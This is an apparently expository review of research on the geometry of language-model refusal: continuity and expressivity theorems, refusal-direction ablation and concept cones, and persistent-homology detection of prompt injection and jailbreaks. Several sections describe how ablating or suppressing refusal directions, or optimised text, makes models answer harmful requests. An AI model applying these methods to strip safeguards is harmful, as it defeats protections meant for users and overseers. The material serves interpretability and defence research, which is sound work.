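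The network refuses an input (x, y) when |x| + |y| > 1, so it answers only inside a diamond with corners at (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). The refusal region has a loop, because a path around the diamond through (2, 0), (0, 2), (−2, 0) and (0, −2) stays in the region but cannot shrink to a point without crossing the diamond. Beshkov (2026), in *Constructive Bounds for the Topological Expressivity of Neural Networks*, builds the d-dimensional version of this shape from 2d hidden units.

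With x as its only input, the network refuses when |x| > 1. It refuses at −2 and 2 but answers at 0, so the refusal region on the input line has two pieces. In the hidden layer, the inputs 2 and −2 become (2, 0) and (0, 2). The straight line between them passes through (1, 1), where the rule would also produce a refusal, so both points lie in the same piece of the refusal region there. But no input produces (1, 1), because x cannot be positive and negative at once.

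Recorded activations would therefore be misleading here. The refused activations lie along two separate rays, so persistent homology would find two clusters even though the refusal region containing them has one piece. With both inputs, a dense enough sample of refused hidden activations would also show a loop that the half-space lacks. If a further layer adds each pair of units to obtain |x| and |y|, it maps x and −x to the same value, and the extra cluster and the loop disappear from the recorded activations too.

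Language models have the parts needed for such folds, including skip connections, which add each layer's input to its output. Ren and Lim (2026) note in *Low-dimensional topology of deep neural networks* that |x| = x + 2 ReLU(−x), so one ReLU unit and a skip connection can fold a coordinate. At x = −3, for example, the sum is −3 + 6 = 3. They also construct an attention layer that approximates the fold near zero. A claim about the pieces or holes of a refusal region is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the layer.

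### What continuity guarantees

Some properties hold whatever the layers compute, as long as small changes in the input cause small changes in the outcome. Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026) prove several of these properties in *The Defense Trilemma*, which studies defences that rewrite prompts before a model reads them. They give each prompt x a score f(x) for how harmful the model's response is, and call the prompt unsafe if the score exceeds a threshold τ.

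Their unsafe region is therefore a region of harmful answers, not of refusals. But the three results below depend only on general properties of f and the space, so they also hold for refusal if we replace f with the refusal probability p and set τ = ½, provided p has the same properties. The proofs have been checked by computer, so only the assumptions are open to question.

If f is continuous, the unsafe region is open, meaning that every unsafe point has a small ball of unsafe points around it. It therefore cannot be an isolated point or an infinitely thin sheet.

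If the space is connected, f is continuous, and both safe and unsafe points exist, then there is a boundary point where f equals τ. For activations, consider the straight line from a refused activation to an answered one. The refusal probability starts above ½ and ends below it, so it must equal ½ somewhere on the line.

The paper's main theorem, which builds on this result, is that no continuous defence can leave every safe prompt unchanged and also make every response safe. Suppose prompts are the numbers from 0 to 1, the score is f(x) = x, and a prompt is safe if its score is below the threshold τ = 0.5. The defence must return x for every x below 0.5, so by continuity it must also return 0.5 at 0.5, which is not safe. The theorem does not cover safety training or defences that reject prompts, so it sets no limit on how well a model can learn to refuse.

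**Minimum size.** Suppose f also has a Lipschitz constant L, which means that moving a distance r changes the score by at most L × r. Around an unsafe point p, the score stays above τ within a distance of (f(p) − τ)/L. That ball lies in a single piece, so the piece containing p has a diameter of at least

2(f(p) − τ)/L

With f(p) = 0.9, τ = 0.5 and L = 2, the minimum is 0.4. The same argument applies to a pocket of compliance if we replace f with the probability of answering.

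Bhatt and colleagues estimated L on a 25-by-25 map of prompts, arranged by how indirectly they asked for unsafe content and how strongly they invoked authority. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, with 82 cells filled, L was 23.63, so an unsafe prompt with a score of 0.9 lies in a piece at least 0.8/23.63 ≈ 0.034 across. If the axes run from 0 to 1, each cell is 0.04 wide, so the theorem allows unsafe pieces smaller than one cell. For GPT-5 mini, with L = 6.13, τ = 0.30 and a peak score of 0.50, the minimum width is about 0.065.

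Both minimum sizes are probably too large, because measurements at a few points can miss the steepest part of the surface. In an earlier run with only 9 cells filled, L for GPT-3.5 Turbo was 11.44, less than half the later value. The measured L also cannot exceed 25, however steep the true surface is, because scores lie between 0 and 1 and the cells are 0.04 apart.

### Does a language model have a usable L?

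*The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020) proves that standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant when its inputs can be arbitrarily large. According to the review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), finite bounds exist within any bounded region, but they grow with sequence length and input size. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) argues that restricting inputs to a bounded region matters little in practice, since real inputs are finite in number and therefore bounded.

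A finite L can still be too large to be useful. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (Newhouse, Hess and colleagues, 2025) describes training transformers, the type of network behind current language models, with a provable upper limit on L. A model with 145 million parameters and a limit below 10 predicted the next token correctly 21% of the time. Matching an ordinary model's 39.4% required raising the limit to 10^264. If a harm score had an L that large, the minimum diameter in the earlier example would be 8 × 10^−265.

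The true constant is probably far smaller, because the limit combines the worst case of every component. On one batch of 393,000 tokens, the largest activation value was 160 in the 10^264 model and 148,480 in the ordinary one. But a guarantee needs a proven upper limit on L, and nobody has a useful one for a large language model's refusals.

The refusal probability p may also be discontinuous. If the model samples its replies, p normally varies smoothly with the activation, because the probability of each reply does. If the model always picks the highest-scoring token, a tiny change in the activation can switch the whole reply and make p jump between 0 and 1. Jumps can also occur in models that send each token to a few of many sub-networks. A surface still divides refusal from compliance, but p may never equal ½ on it.

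### Prompts are separate points

The assumption of a connected space is the hardest to defend for prompts, because no prompt lies halfway between two others that differ in one token. Bhatt and colleagues themselves give the simplest counterexample, a space with only two prompts, one safe and one unsafe. A defence that replaces the unsafe prompt with the safe one is continuous, leaves the safe prompt unchanged and makes every response safe.

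They answer the objection in two ways. The first is to extend the scores of any finite set of prompts to a continuous function on a connected space, where the theorems hold. Such an extension always exists, but there are infinitely many. If two neighbouring prompts score 0.2 and 0.8, one extension crosses 0.5 midway between them, another crosses it close to the first prompt, and a third crosses it several times. The boundary point that the theorems guarantee depends on which extension is chosen and need not correspond to any text.

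Their other answer does not assume continuity. In any chain of prompts that starts safe and ends at or above the threshold, two neighbouring prompts must lie on different sides of it. For example, if a researcher turns a refused prompt into an answered one by changing one word at a time, at least one of those changes must flip the outcome. They also prove that a defence on a finite set of prompts that leaves safe prompts unchanged and makes every response safe must map at least two different prompts to the same one. This is a mild restriction, since a defender may want to replace many harmful prompts with one harmless prompt.

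The activations that real prompts produce are separate points too. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove that under common conditions, different prompts almost surely give different last-token activations. In billions of comparisons across six models, they found no two prompts with the same activation. The proof assumes smooth activation functions and exact arithmetic, so rounding could still give two prompts the same activation.

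The number of prompts is huge but finite. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^250 prompts of 50 tokens. In a strict topological sense, each refused prompt's activation is therefore a separate piece with no hole. Questions about pieces and holes make sense only at a chosen distance scale, as in a barcode, or for the whole activation space, which is connected.

The continuity theorems apply to the whole activation space, but the ball that guarantees the refusal region a minimum size may contain no activation that a second prompt could produce. Such a ball matters little in practice to an attacker who can only type text, though a researcher who inserts activations directly can test the prediction that it exists.

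### What width and depth allow

Other theorems describe which regions a network can form given its depth (the number of layers) and the width of each layer (the number of units). Nguyen and colleagues prove that every decision region is connected if no layer is wider than the one before it, counting the input as a layer. The theorem also requires weight matrices of full rank and an activation function that always increases and takes every real value, such as leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative inputs instead of setting them to zero.

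Their proof starts from the convex region in the last hidden layer and works backwards through the network. Under these conditions, the set of inputs that a layer maps into an open, connected region is also open and connected. The conclusion can fail when a layer has one more unit than the input dimension. The toy network with x as its only input has two hidden units, and its refusal region has two pieces.

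Beise and colleagues allow ordinary ReLU and conclude instead that if no layer is wider than the input, every piece of every decision region extends to infinity, so neither refusal nor compliance can form an enclosed island. They also give an example in which a region is still disconnected inside a bounded box. Real activations occupy a bounded part of the space, so two pieces that join only far outside it would be separate in practice.

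Adding one unit changes this result too. According to *On transversality of bent hyperplane arrangements and the topological expressiveness of ReLU neural networks* (2020), a decision region can have at most one bounded piece when the network has a single hidden layer with one more unit than the input dimension. Three units would therefore be enough to enclose an area of compliance in the toy network's input plane, but the area would be a triangle instead of a diamond.

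None of these limits applies to a language model. Llama 3 8B, for example, has activations of 4,096 numbers and MLP layers with 14,336 units, far more than one extra unit. Skip connections would remove the limits even without that width. In *ResNet with one-neuron hidden layers is a Universal Approximator*, Lin and Jegelka (2018) trained networks to separate a disc from a surrounding ring. Ordinary networks with two units per layer failed at every depth tested, while networks with skip connections and one unit per hidden layer learned a bounded region when they had two or more hidden layers.

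Ren and Lim prove a related limit and test it experimentally. A network three units wide with ordinary ReLU layers cannot fully separate two interlocking rings in three dimensions, however deep it is. The best of their ReLU networks reached 92.8% accuracy. With skip connections, or with the non-monotonic function GELU in place of ReLU, some runs reached 100%. Language models have skip connections and attention, and many use GELU or similar functions, so they have several ways to avoid this limit.

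Each of the two rings has one loop whether or not they are linked, so separate barcodes for refused and answered activations cannot show whether the two clouds are linked. In 4,096 dimensions, though, two rings can always be pulled apart without crossing. Linking of the kind Ren and Lim study would need two clouds whose dimensions add up to 4,095.

Depth determines how complicated a region can become for a given number of units. Ergen and Grillo (2023), in *Topological Expressivity of ReLU Neural Networks*, build networks that fold the input space repeatedly and then cut it, much as someone folds paper before cutting out a pattern. For d inputs and L hidden layers of widths n₁, …, n_L, with the last at least 4d wide, let

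M = product of 2⌊n_ℓ / 2d⌋ over all hidden layers except the last

Up to constant factors, the region can have M^d × n_L pieces and M × n_L loops. Both numbers grow exponentially with depth, but only polynomially with width at a fixed depth. Even with two hidden layers, the region can have more pieces and holes than any chosen number if the layers are wide enough. Small changes to the weights leave the counts in the construction unchanged, so the weights do not have to be tuned exactly.

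For a ReLU network with roughly the dimensions of a language model (4,096 inputs and 32 hidden layers of 16,384 units), each hidden layer except the last contributes a factor of 4 to M, so M is 4^31, or about 4.6 × 10^18. Ignoring constant factors, the formulas allow about 10^23 loops and 10^76,000 pieces. Ergen and Grillo's upper bound on the number of pieces is about 10^552,000. A transformer has a different architecture, so these numbers are only a rough guide, but a study of a few thousand prompts could not find more pieces than bounds of this size allow.

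These constructions use hand-chosen weights, and training may produce much simpler regions. Swaminathan and Akgün (2026), in *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers*, note that the width and depth theorems do not settle whether trained classifiers' regions have holes. They filled in every loop they tested in six pretrained image classifiers.

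## Intervention experiments: refusal directions and cones

The theorems allow refusal regions of almost any shape, so evidence about their actual shape has to come from trained language models. Intervention experiments change a model's activations partway through the computation, let the remaining layers run, and check whether the model refuses. Because the prompt stays the same, any systematic change in the replies comes from the changed activations.

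Recording activations alone cannot show that a direction causes refusal. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) used questions about things that do not exist, which a model should decline to answer. One direction in activation space separated these perfectly from questions about real things. Adding activity along that direction was expected to increase refusals, but the model refused less often and made up more answers. The direction had captured differences in how the prompts were built.

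### Adding and removing a direction

Arditi and colleagues computed their refusal direction as a difference of means. For a fixed layer and token position, with n harmful and m harmless prompts,

r = (1/n) Σ x(harmful prompt) − (1/m) Σ x(harmless prompt)

where x is the activation. Writing r̂ for r scaled to length 1, there are two standard interventions:

- Addition: x′ = x + αr, where α sets the strength.
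- Ablation: x′ = x − (r̂ · x) r̂, which removes all activity along r.

If r̂ = (1, 0) and x = (3, 4), ablation gives (0, 4), and adding 2r̂ gives (5, 4).

In 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters, ablating one direction, r, made the models answer harmful requests they would normally refuse, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. The researchers computed candidate directions at many layers and several token positions, then kept the one that controlled refusal best on separate prompts. This selection step helps explain why their direction worked when the one in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* did not. Although r may mix harmfulness with refusal, the tests measured refusal.

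### Cones of directions

In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) used optimisation to search for refusal directions. They started from a random vector and adjusted it in small steps to reduce three penalties. The penalties applied when the model still refused harmful prompts after the vector was ablated, still answered harmless prompts after it was added, or changed its replies to harmless prompts after it was ablated.

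The experiments used models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. The optimised directions controlled refusal about as well as the difference-of-means directions or better, with fewer side effects. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating the difference-of-means direction lowered the score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, from 55.8 to 47.8, while ablating the optimised direction lowered it only to 51.4.

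They then looked for several perpendicular unit vectors b₁, …, b_N for which every non-negative combination also controls refusal:

R = {λ₁b₁ + … + λ_N b_N : all λᵢ ≥ 0, not all zero}

This set is a concept cone. It excludes negative weights because subtracting a refusal direction weakens refusal. At each step, the search applied the three penalties to the basis vectors and to random directions inside the cone, then made the basis vectors perpendicular again. The researchers tested each finished cone by sampling 256 directions from it and measuring how well ablating each one worked on harmful prompts. They found cones of up to five dimensions in every model.

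The count of five depends on how many weak directions one accepts, because more of the sampled directions worked poorly as the number of dimensions grew. In Gemma 2 2B, performance dropped markedly beyond four dimensions. Within the Qwen 2.5 family, it dropped faster in smaller models, perhaps because their activation vectors have fewer entries (1,536 in the 1.5B model, 5,120 in the 14B model) and leave less room for separate directions.

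A refusal region that is a half-space can still produce a concept cone, under both ablation and addition. Suppose a model refuses whenever x + y > 1, harmful prompts have the activation (1, 1), and harmless prompts have (0, 0). Ablating the horizontal direction moves (1, 1) to (0, 1), and ablating the vertical direction moves it to (1, 0). In both cases x + y = 1, so the model answers. Ablating any direction between these two also prevents refusal. For example, ablating (0.6, 0.8) moves (1, 1) to (0.16, −0.12). Adding 1.1 times any of these unit vectors to (0, 0) causes a refusal. The directions from horizontal to vertical therefore form a two-dimensional concept cone.

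### Orthogonal directions and independent mechanisms

Removing activity along one direction does not change the activity along a perpendicular direction in the same layer. It can still do so in later layers, because they transform activations non-linearly. Wollschläger and colleagues tested this with an optimised refusal direction perpendicular to the difference-of-means direction. On 128 harmful prompts, ablating either direction weakened the other in later layers.

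They therefore defined a stricter condition, representational independence. Two directions λ and μ meet it if ablating either one leaves the cosine between the activation and the other unchanged at every layer. With an added penalty for violations, the search found several such directions. Each affected refusal much more than a random vector did, although those found later had less effect.

In Gemma 2 2B, ablating several independent directions together worked better than ablating one, and with four or more it worked better than ablating the difference of means. Combining difference-of-means directions from different layers did not produce a similar gain. The researchers conclude that several distinct mechanisms drive refusal, but independent directions can also contribute to a single threshold. In the half-plane example, the model refuses based on the sum of x and y. Removing x leaves y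 unchanged, but removing both lowers the sum more than removing either one alone.

They also asked whether text could move activations along these directions, or only a researcher with access to the model. Text optimised to suppress one independent direction made the model comply with 36% of harmful prompts. The optimisation also rewarded compliance directly, so suppressing the direction may account for only part of that figure. All the directions were trained on the same target replies, which may have hidden other mechanisms. The researchers do not rule out further regions that control refusal.

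### How many directions are needed

Finding five directions that work doesn't show that all five are needed. Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, define steering dimensionality as the smallest number of directions that reliably controls a behaviour. Each extra direction up to that number should strengthen both addition and ablation, and any beyond it should add little. They tested one, two, three and five directions in Qwen2.5 3B and Llama 3.1 8B, using three extraction methods.

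In both models, a single direction computed from harmful and harmless prompts was enough for safety refusals. Different extraction methods produced different directions that worked about equally well, as we would expect if refusal directions form a cone.

The result was different when the model was prompted to refuse everything, including questions such as how nuclear fission differs from fusion. For these refusals, Wang and colleagues computed directions from refusing and affirmative replies to the same harmless questions, which holds harmfulness constant. Even five directions did not control these refusals reliably. Ablating them had little effect in Llama and made Qwen's replies less coherent. Ablating the safety directions also did little to stop instructed refusals.

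The researchers infer that instructed refusal has a richer geometry. However, they took their directions from the last token of a finished reply, so the directions may reflect the reply's wording more than the decision to refuse. These five directions were insufficient, but a different five, or even a single different direction, might work.

### Eleven kinds of refusal

Joad and colleagues computed a difference-of-means direction for each of 11 prompt sets, including hate speech, help with crime, professional advice, incomplete questions and requests beyond a model's abilities. They computed each direction from 32 prompts that called for a refusal or another form of non-compliance and 32 benign ones. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarity between two directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and several pairs were nearly perpendicular.

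Adding any of these directions had nearly the same effect on refusal. The models had originally refused half of the harmful test prompts and half of the benign ones. In Gemma, adding the direction for help with crime raised both rates to 100%, while adding the direction for requests that treat the model as a person raised the rate to 100% on harmful prompts and 97% on benign ones. Across all 11 directions and three models, the share of prompts handled correctly stayed between 47.5% and 53.5%, so no direction improved the model's ability to distinguish harmful prompts from benign ones. However, rates near 100% leave little room for differences between directions, and at lower strengths the directions for non-safety refusals took effect somewhat more gradually.

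The differences were larger under ablation. Ablating the direction from a general set of safety prompts reversed only 12.5% of refusals of harmful prompts in Qwen 7B, 14.1% in Llama 3 8B and 1.8% in Gemma. Ablating a direction from a mixture of all 11 sets reversed 87.1%, 69.5% and 81.1%, respectively. The low figures are hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that ablating the safety direction alone made safety refusals collapse, unless the tests differed substantially.

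The gap between addition and ablation may occur because the model refuses when any of several thresholds is crossed. Adding activity along one direction could then cause a refusal by itself, but removing it would leave the other thresholds able to trigger one. Topic could also explain the pattern, since a direction computed from prompts about crime includes activity related to crime but not to refusal. Mixing 11 sets averages out much of this unrelated activity.

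Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to find what the directions share. These networks rewrite an activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. A small core of refusal features recurred across the prompt sets, while other features appeared in only one or a few sets. When the researchers rebuilt each direction from its refusal features, the average cosine similarity with the original ranged from 0.85 to 0.97.

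The directions differed more in the kind of refusal they produced. In *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, Khindkar and Povarova (2026) tested Gemma 2 9B on ten prompts about itself that it normally declined, such as requests for its system prompt. Adding a direction computed from harmful and harmless prompts raised the rate of words and phrases about harm or illegality from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens, while random directions of the same length gave at most 2.16. The model still refused more than 80% of the time.

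This experiment nearly tests whether the refusal region is connected, because it moved activations in a straight line from one kind of refusal towards another, and they mostly stayed inside the region. But the researchers tested only four intervention strengths, and the line may not end where the activations of harmful prompts lie.

Their ablations were more selective. Removing 250 features linked to harmful content cut the refusal rate on harmful prompts from 100% to 55%, while the rate on questions about the model stayed at 100%. Removing 250 features linked to questions about the model cut the rate on those questions to 35% and left the rate on harmful prompts at 95%. Each test used only 10 to 20 prompts.

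### Recognising harm and acting on it

Although the directions for harmfulness and refusal are nearly perpendicular, adding either one makes a model refuse harmless requests. To separate their roles, Zhao and colleagues asked the model after each request whether the request could cause harm. The model had to answer "Certainly" or "No". It answered "No" for a request to make a cake. Adding the harmfulness direction changed this to "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction did not. The model answered "Certainly" for a request to make a bomb, and subtracting the harmfulness direction changed this to "No".

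Adding the refusal direction to the bomb request also produced "No", which literally means that the request is harmless. A commenter on Zhao and colleagues' post about the work objected that answering "No" differs from declining to answer. The researchers replied that the direction may act at a shallow level, by making refusal words more likely. The experiment is therefore better evidence that harmfulness has a separate role than that the refusal direction represents the decision to decline.

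They also report that harmfulness directions vary more between types of risk than refusal directions do. Most of Joad and colleagues' 11 directions are derived by comparing harmful or otherwise problematic prompts with benign ones, so some of the variation among the 11 may come from harmfulness.

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing without Acting*, isolated recognition from refusal by switching off attention heads, the parallel units within an attention step, that contribute most to refusal. Their recognition direction separates malicious from benign prompts with those heads off. Their execution direction comes from a double difference:

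(malicious, heads on − malicious, heads off) − (benign, heads on − benign, heads off)

The subtraction cancels any effect of the heads common to both kinds of prompt. In Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, the cosine between the two directions rose from about −0.9 in early layers to roughly the value for random vectors in deep layers. Wu and colleagues conclude that a model can recognise harm in its later layers without refusing.

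Wollschläger and colleagues showed that perpendicular directions can still affect each other, so the interventions are better evidence than perpendicularity. The interventions clearly support the conclusion in only one of the three models, Llama. When the researchers added the recognition direction on ambiguous prompts, Llama interpreted 42% of the prompts as malicious and refused only 9.5% of those. Mistral interpreted 74% as malicious and Qwen 96%, and both refused more than 93% of those.

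### Safety refusals and knowledge refusals

*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* compares the two kinds of refusal on 213 matched sets of four prompts. Each set has one request that the model lacks the knowledge to answer, one that is unsafe, and an answerable counterpart to each, all on the same topic and in similar wording. A set might ask for the phone numbers of an invented person, a private individual and two public offices. The six models were Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and a version of each with extra refusal training. Every model refused the unknowable and unsafe requests and answered their counterparts, so each pair compares a refused prompt with an answered one, although in the safety pairs the refused prompt is also the harmful one.

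The average difference between refused prompts and their counterparts gives one direction for knowledge and one for safety. At the layer where the two directions were most similar, their cosine was between 0.699 and 0.794, depending on the model. The paper also reports that projecting each unit-length direction onto the line midway between them gives 0.92 to 0.95. These values follow from the cosine c by the formula √((1 + c)/2), so they are not additional evidence of similarity. The same formula gives 0.71 for perpendicular directions.

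Linear probes showed that the overlap is uneven. A probe trained to separate unsafe prompts from their counterparts was 80% to 86% accurate on the knowledge pairs, but one trained on the knowledge pairs was only 58% to 63% accurate on the safety pairs, where guessing would give 50%. The parts specific to each kind of refusal diverged sharply only in the last layers, so the researchers propose that a model first commits to refusing and then specifies the reason.

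Interventions gave this account some causal support. Adding either direction generally made the models refuse more answerable prompts, with a strong effect in the Llama version with extra training and a weaker one in the Gemma version. In one matched example, adding only the knowledge-specific part made the model cite missing information in its refusal, while adding the safety-specific part made it cite safety.

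### Refusal after written reasoning

In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) studied an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it replies. They computed a direction from refused harmful prompts and harmless prompts, then subtracted it from the model's activations on 100 other harmful prompts that the model normally refused.

| Intervention on activations | Written reasoning | Harmful prompts answered |
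|---|---|---|
| None | Original | 0% |
| Subtract direction | Original | 39% |
| Subtract direction | Removed | 70% |
| Subtract direction | Rewritten during the intervention | 94% |
| None | Reused from the intervention | 48% |

The original reasoning kept many replies on the refusal side of the boundary despite the intervention, while the rewritten reasoning moved almost half of them across without any intervention. The refusal boundary in activation space therefore shifts with the text the model has already written, so a map made with one piece of reasoning may not hold for another. Part of the rise to 94% may also come from the intervention having more tokens to act on. The experiment covered only one model.

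### What a direction reveals about a region

An intervention can show that moving an activation in a particular direction changes whether the model refuses, provided that moving it the same distance in random directions does not. When the intervention changes the outcome, the starting and end points are on opposite sides of the refusal boundary. If refusal also becomes steadily more likely as the intervention gets stronger, the line between the two points contains no separate pocket of compliance within the tested range, but this does not establish anything about activations away from that line.

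Two models can have the same concept cone but refusal regions with different topology. Suppose the model in the half-plane example instead follows the earlier toy network's rule and refuses whenever |x| + |y| > 1. It still refuses at (1, 1) and answers at (0, 0). Ablating (0.6, 0.8) moves (1, 1) to (0.16, −0.12), where |x| + |y| is 0.28 and the model answers. The other directions from horizontal to vertical also pass the same tests as before, so the concept cone is identical. But the refusal region now has a loop, while the half-plane has none. The cone is convex and has no holes in either case, because it is a set of directions and not the set of activations that lead to refusal.

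The strength of an intervention doesn't directly measure the region's size either. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) added refusal directions on questions that models had answered wrongly. Gemma 2 2B then refused up to 87% of these questions and Qwen3 up to 30%, but the strengths that worked differed about tenfold between models, partly because their activations differ in length. Shifts in the opposite direction that were shorter than Gemma's typical activation left at least 26 of 30 refusals in place. Comparing how far refusal extends in different models therefore requires measuring distances relative to the length of their activations, in many directions and from many prompts.

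## Persistent homology of activations under attack

Persistent homology describes how the activations of many prompts lie relative to one another. Intervention experiments reveal little about this because they change one activation at a time. At ICLR 2026, Fay and colleagues presented the main study that applies persistent homology to models under attack. They compared the barcodes of activations from normal and adversarial inputs in six chat models with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters, and concluded that attacks simplify the shape of the point cloud in a consistent way. They did not compare the barcodes of refused and answered prompts, so the study bears on refusal only indirectly.

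### Clean and attacked documents

The main experiment concerns indirect prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text the user wants the model to process. It uses the TaskTracker dataset from *Get my drift?* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2024). Each of its more than 62,000 test inputs combines a user's request, such as a question about an encyclopedia article, with a passage of text. In the attacked half, the passage also contains a second task, which may be a coding exercise, a harmful question or a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get past safety training).

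Abdelnabi and colleagues added a fixed instruction telling the model to list the requests it was about to carry out, and recorded the activation at the last token of that instruction. The point clouds therefore describe models about to list their tasks, whereas most refusal studies record activations just before the model replies.

At five layers of each model, Fay and colleagues drew 64 random subsamples of clean activations and 64 of attacked ones, each containing 4,096 activations. They computed a barcode of connected components and loops for each subsample, which took about 37 seconds on a graphics processor, then reduced each barcode to 41 summary numbers.

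Many of these numbers are correlated, so the researchers dropped any that had a correlation above 0.5 with one they had already kept. This left four to nine per layer in Mistral 7B. They then trained a logistic regression, a classifier that uses a weighted sum of the remaining numbers, on 70% of the barcodes. It labelled the other 30% as clean or attacked with an accuracy of 1.00 at every layer tested in all six models.

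### The pattern and its exceptions

Under attack, the H0 bars died later on average, and there were fewer loops, which formed at larger scales and lasted longer. Fay and colleagues call this pattern topological compression. "Compression" here refers to the drop in the number of loops, since the attacked activations lay further apart than the clean ones.

The later H0 deaths appeared in all six models. The number of loops fell in most of them, but it rose in the last layer tested in Phi-3 mini, the smallest model, and changed inconsistently in Llama 3 70B, the largest. Loops lasted longer except in the last layer tested in Mixtral 8x7B, where their lifetimes were shorter.

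The pattern was also much weaker in the first layer than in later ones. In Mistral 7B, attacked clouds had about 4 fewer loops than clean ones at layer 1 and about 155 fewer at layer 16. At layer 1, the average loop length was the same for both to four decimal places. The paper's abstract describes a signature that "emerges early in the network", which is true of the classifier's accuracy but much less so of the loops.

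### Spacing, scale and loops

The mean H0 death, which measures how far apart neighbouring activations are, separated clean from attacked barcodes better than any other statistic at every layer of Mistral. Fay and colleagues caution that this result does not make loops (H1) unimportant, because the H0 and H1 statistics are strongly correlated. But the correlation also means that loops add little information beyond the spacing.

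Much of the change in the loops may also be a change of scale. In the last layer of Mistral, attacks raised the mean birth of loops by 14.74 and the mean death by 15.06, but the mean length by only 0.32. Uniform stretching multiplies births, deaths and lengths by the same factor, so it would produce these shifts if the average loop died at a scale about 2% larger than the one at which it formed.

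Loops that brief are plausible. In a separate test on clean data at layer 16 of Mistral, the median loop death was 71.59, about 3% larger than the median birth of 69.36. Extra variation in many directions would have an effect similar to stretching, as Hiraoka and colleagues showed for noise.

A uniform stretch cannot change the number of loops or their persistence entropy. In Mistral's last layer, attacked clouds had 166 fewer loops and an entropy 0.22 lower. These two findings overlap, because losing a fifth of the loops would by itself lower the entropy by ln 1.25 ≈ 0.22 if the relative lengths of the loops kept the same distribution. The number of loops is therefore the best evidence that the shape changed and not just the size, but it also varied the most between models.

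The greater spread may simply reflect more varied inputs. Attacked inputs contain everything clean inputs do, plus a second task drawn from several datasets on very different subjects, and this variety would normally make the activations more varied even if the added text were harmless. A control could test this by adding equally varied but harmless text to the clean passages and checking whether the barcodes change in the same way.

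One of the paper's checks suggests that topology may not be needed to find the spread. For each input, Fay and colleagues subtracted the activation recorded before the model read the passage from the one recorded afterwards, then measured the average cosine distance between these difference vectors. In deeper layers, the attacked vectors generally pointed in more varied directions than the clean ones, although the reverse held in the middle layers of Llama 3 70B. Because cosine distance depends on the vectors' angles and not their lengths, this result also counts against the idea that attacks only make activations longer.

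### Batches and single prompts

The barcode classifier labels batches of 4,096 activations, each either all clean or all attacked, so an accuracy of 1.00 does not mean that it can recognise every attacked prompt. Fay and colleagues compared it with linear classifiers that label one activation at a time, trained and tested on 1,000 clean and 1,000 attacked examples. In layer 1 of Mistral, logistic regression was 87% accurate and linear discriminant analysis was 99.5% accurate. From layer 8 onwards, both were at least 99.5% accurate on the raw activations. The researchers conclude that barcodes generally do better, especially in early layers.

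The comparison favours the barcodes because pooling prompts makes even a small difference easy to detect. Suppose a measurement averages 0 on clean prompts and 0.2 on attacked ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. A cut-off at 0.1 classifies 54% of single prompts correctly. If we average the measurement over 100 prompts, its standard deviation falls to 0.1 and the same cut-off is right 84% of the time. Over 4,096 prompts, the standard deviation is about 0.016 and the cut-off makes almost no errors. This classifier uses no topology, so a fair baseline for barcodes would be a simple statistic of the same batches, such as their average activation or average pairwise distance.

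The batches also overlap. With about 31,000 inputs per class, two subsamples of 4,096 share about 540 activations on average. More importantly, about 99.8% of the activations in a test batch also appear in at least one training batch. The reported accuracy therefore shows that the classifier can recognise new draws from the same two pools, but not that it would work on new prompts or new kinds of attack.

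Fay and colleagues repeated the analysis with fewer, smaller subsamples and still got perfect results at layers 16 and 32 from 30 subsamples of 100 activations per class. If drawn from the full pools, subsamples that small would share few activations, so overlap does not explain the accuracy. The difference between the pools is real, but its cause is an open question.

Single-prompt methods are more practical for detection. Abdelnabi and colleagues trained linear probes on the change in activation after the model reads the passage, and tested them on kinds of attack absent from training. They report the AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen attacked prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. In Mistral 7B, the AUC was 0.701 at the first layer, 0.984 at the eighth and 0.999 at the last. In Llama 3 70B, it peaked at 0.994 and fell to 0.933 by the last layer.

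Other single-prompt detectors use geometry more directly. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) describes one that ranks a set of benign and malicious reference prompts by their distance from a new prompt at every layer, then flags unusual sequences of ranks. Jailbreak prompts tended to start near the malicious references and move towards the benign ones in deeper layers. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) describes a simpler detector, a small classifier trained on activations and attention outputs to separate jailbreaks from benign prompts. Like Fay and colleagues, both studies compare attacked prompts with ordinary ones rather than refused prompts with answered ones.

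*Topological Attribution Distance (TAD)* (Fayyazi, Zuzak and Yang, 2026) criticises the barcode method because it needs batches of inputs of the same kind, cannot assess a single response and is unsuitable for real-time use. The need for uniform batches would be a bigger problem with real traffic. If 1% of prompts contained an injection, a batch of 4,096 would include about 41 attacked activations among more than 4,000 clean ones, a mixture unlike anything in the classifier's training data.

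Their alternative computes a barcode from the tokens of a single response. To find which security log influenced an answer, they remove each log from the prompt in turn and measure how much the response's barcodes change across the layers. This identified the right log with an average accuracy of 97% across four models. The method traces sources and does not detect attacks, but it shows that barcodes of single responses can carry usable information.

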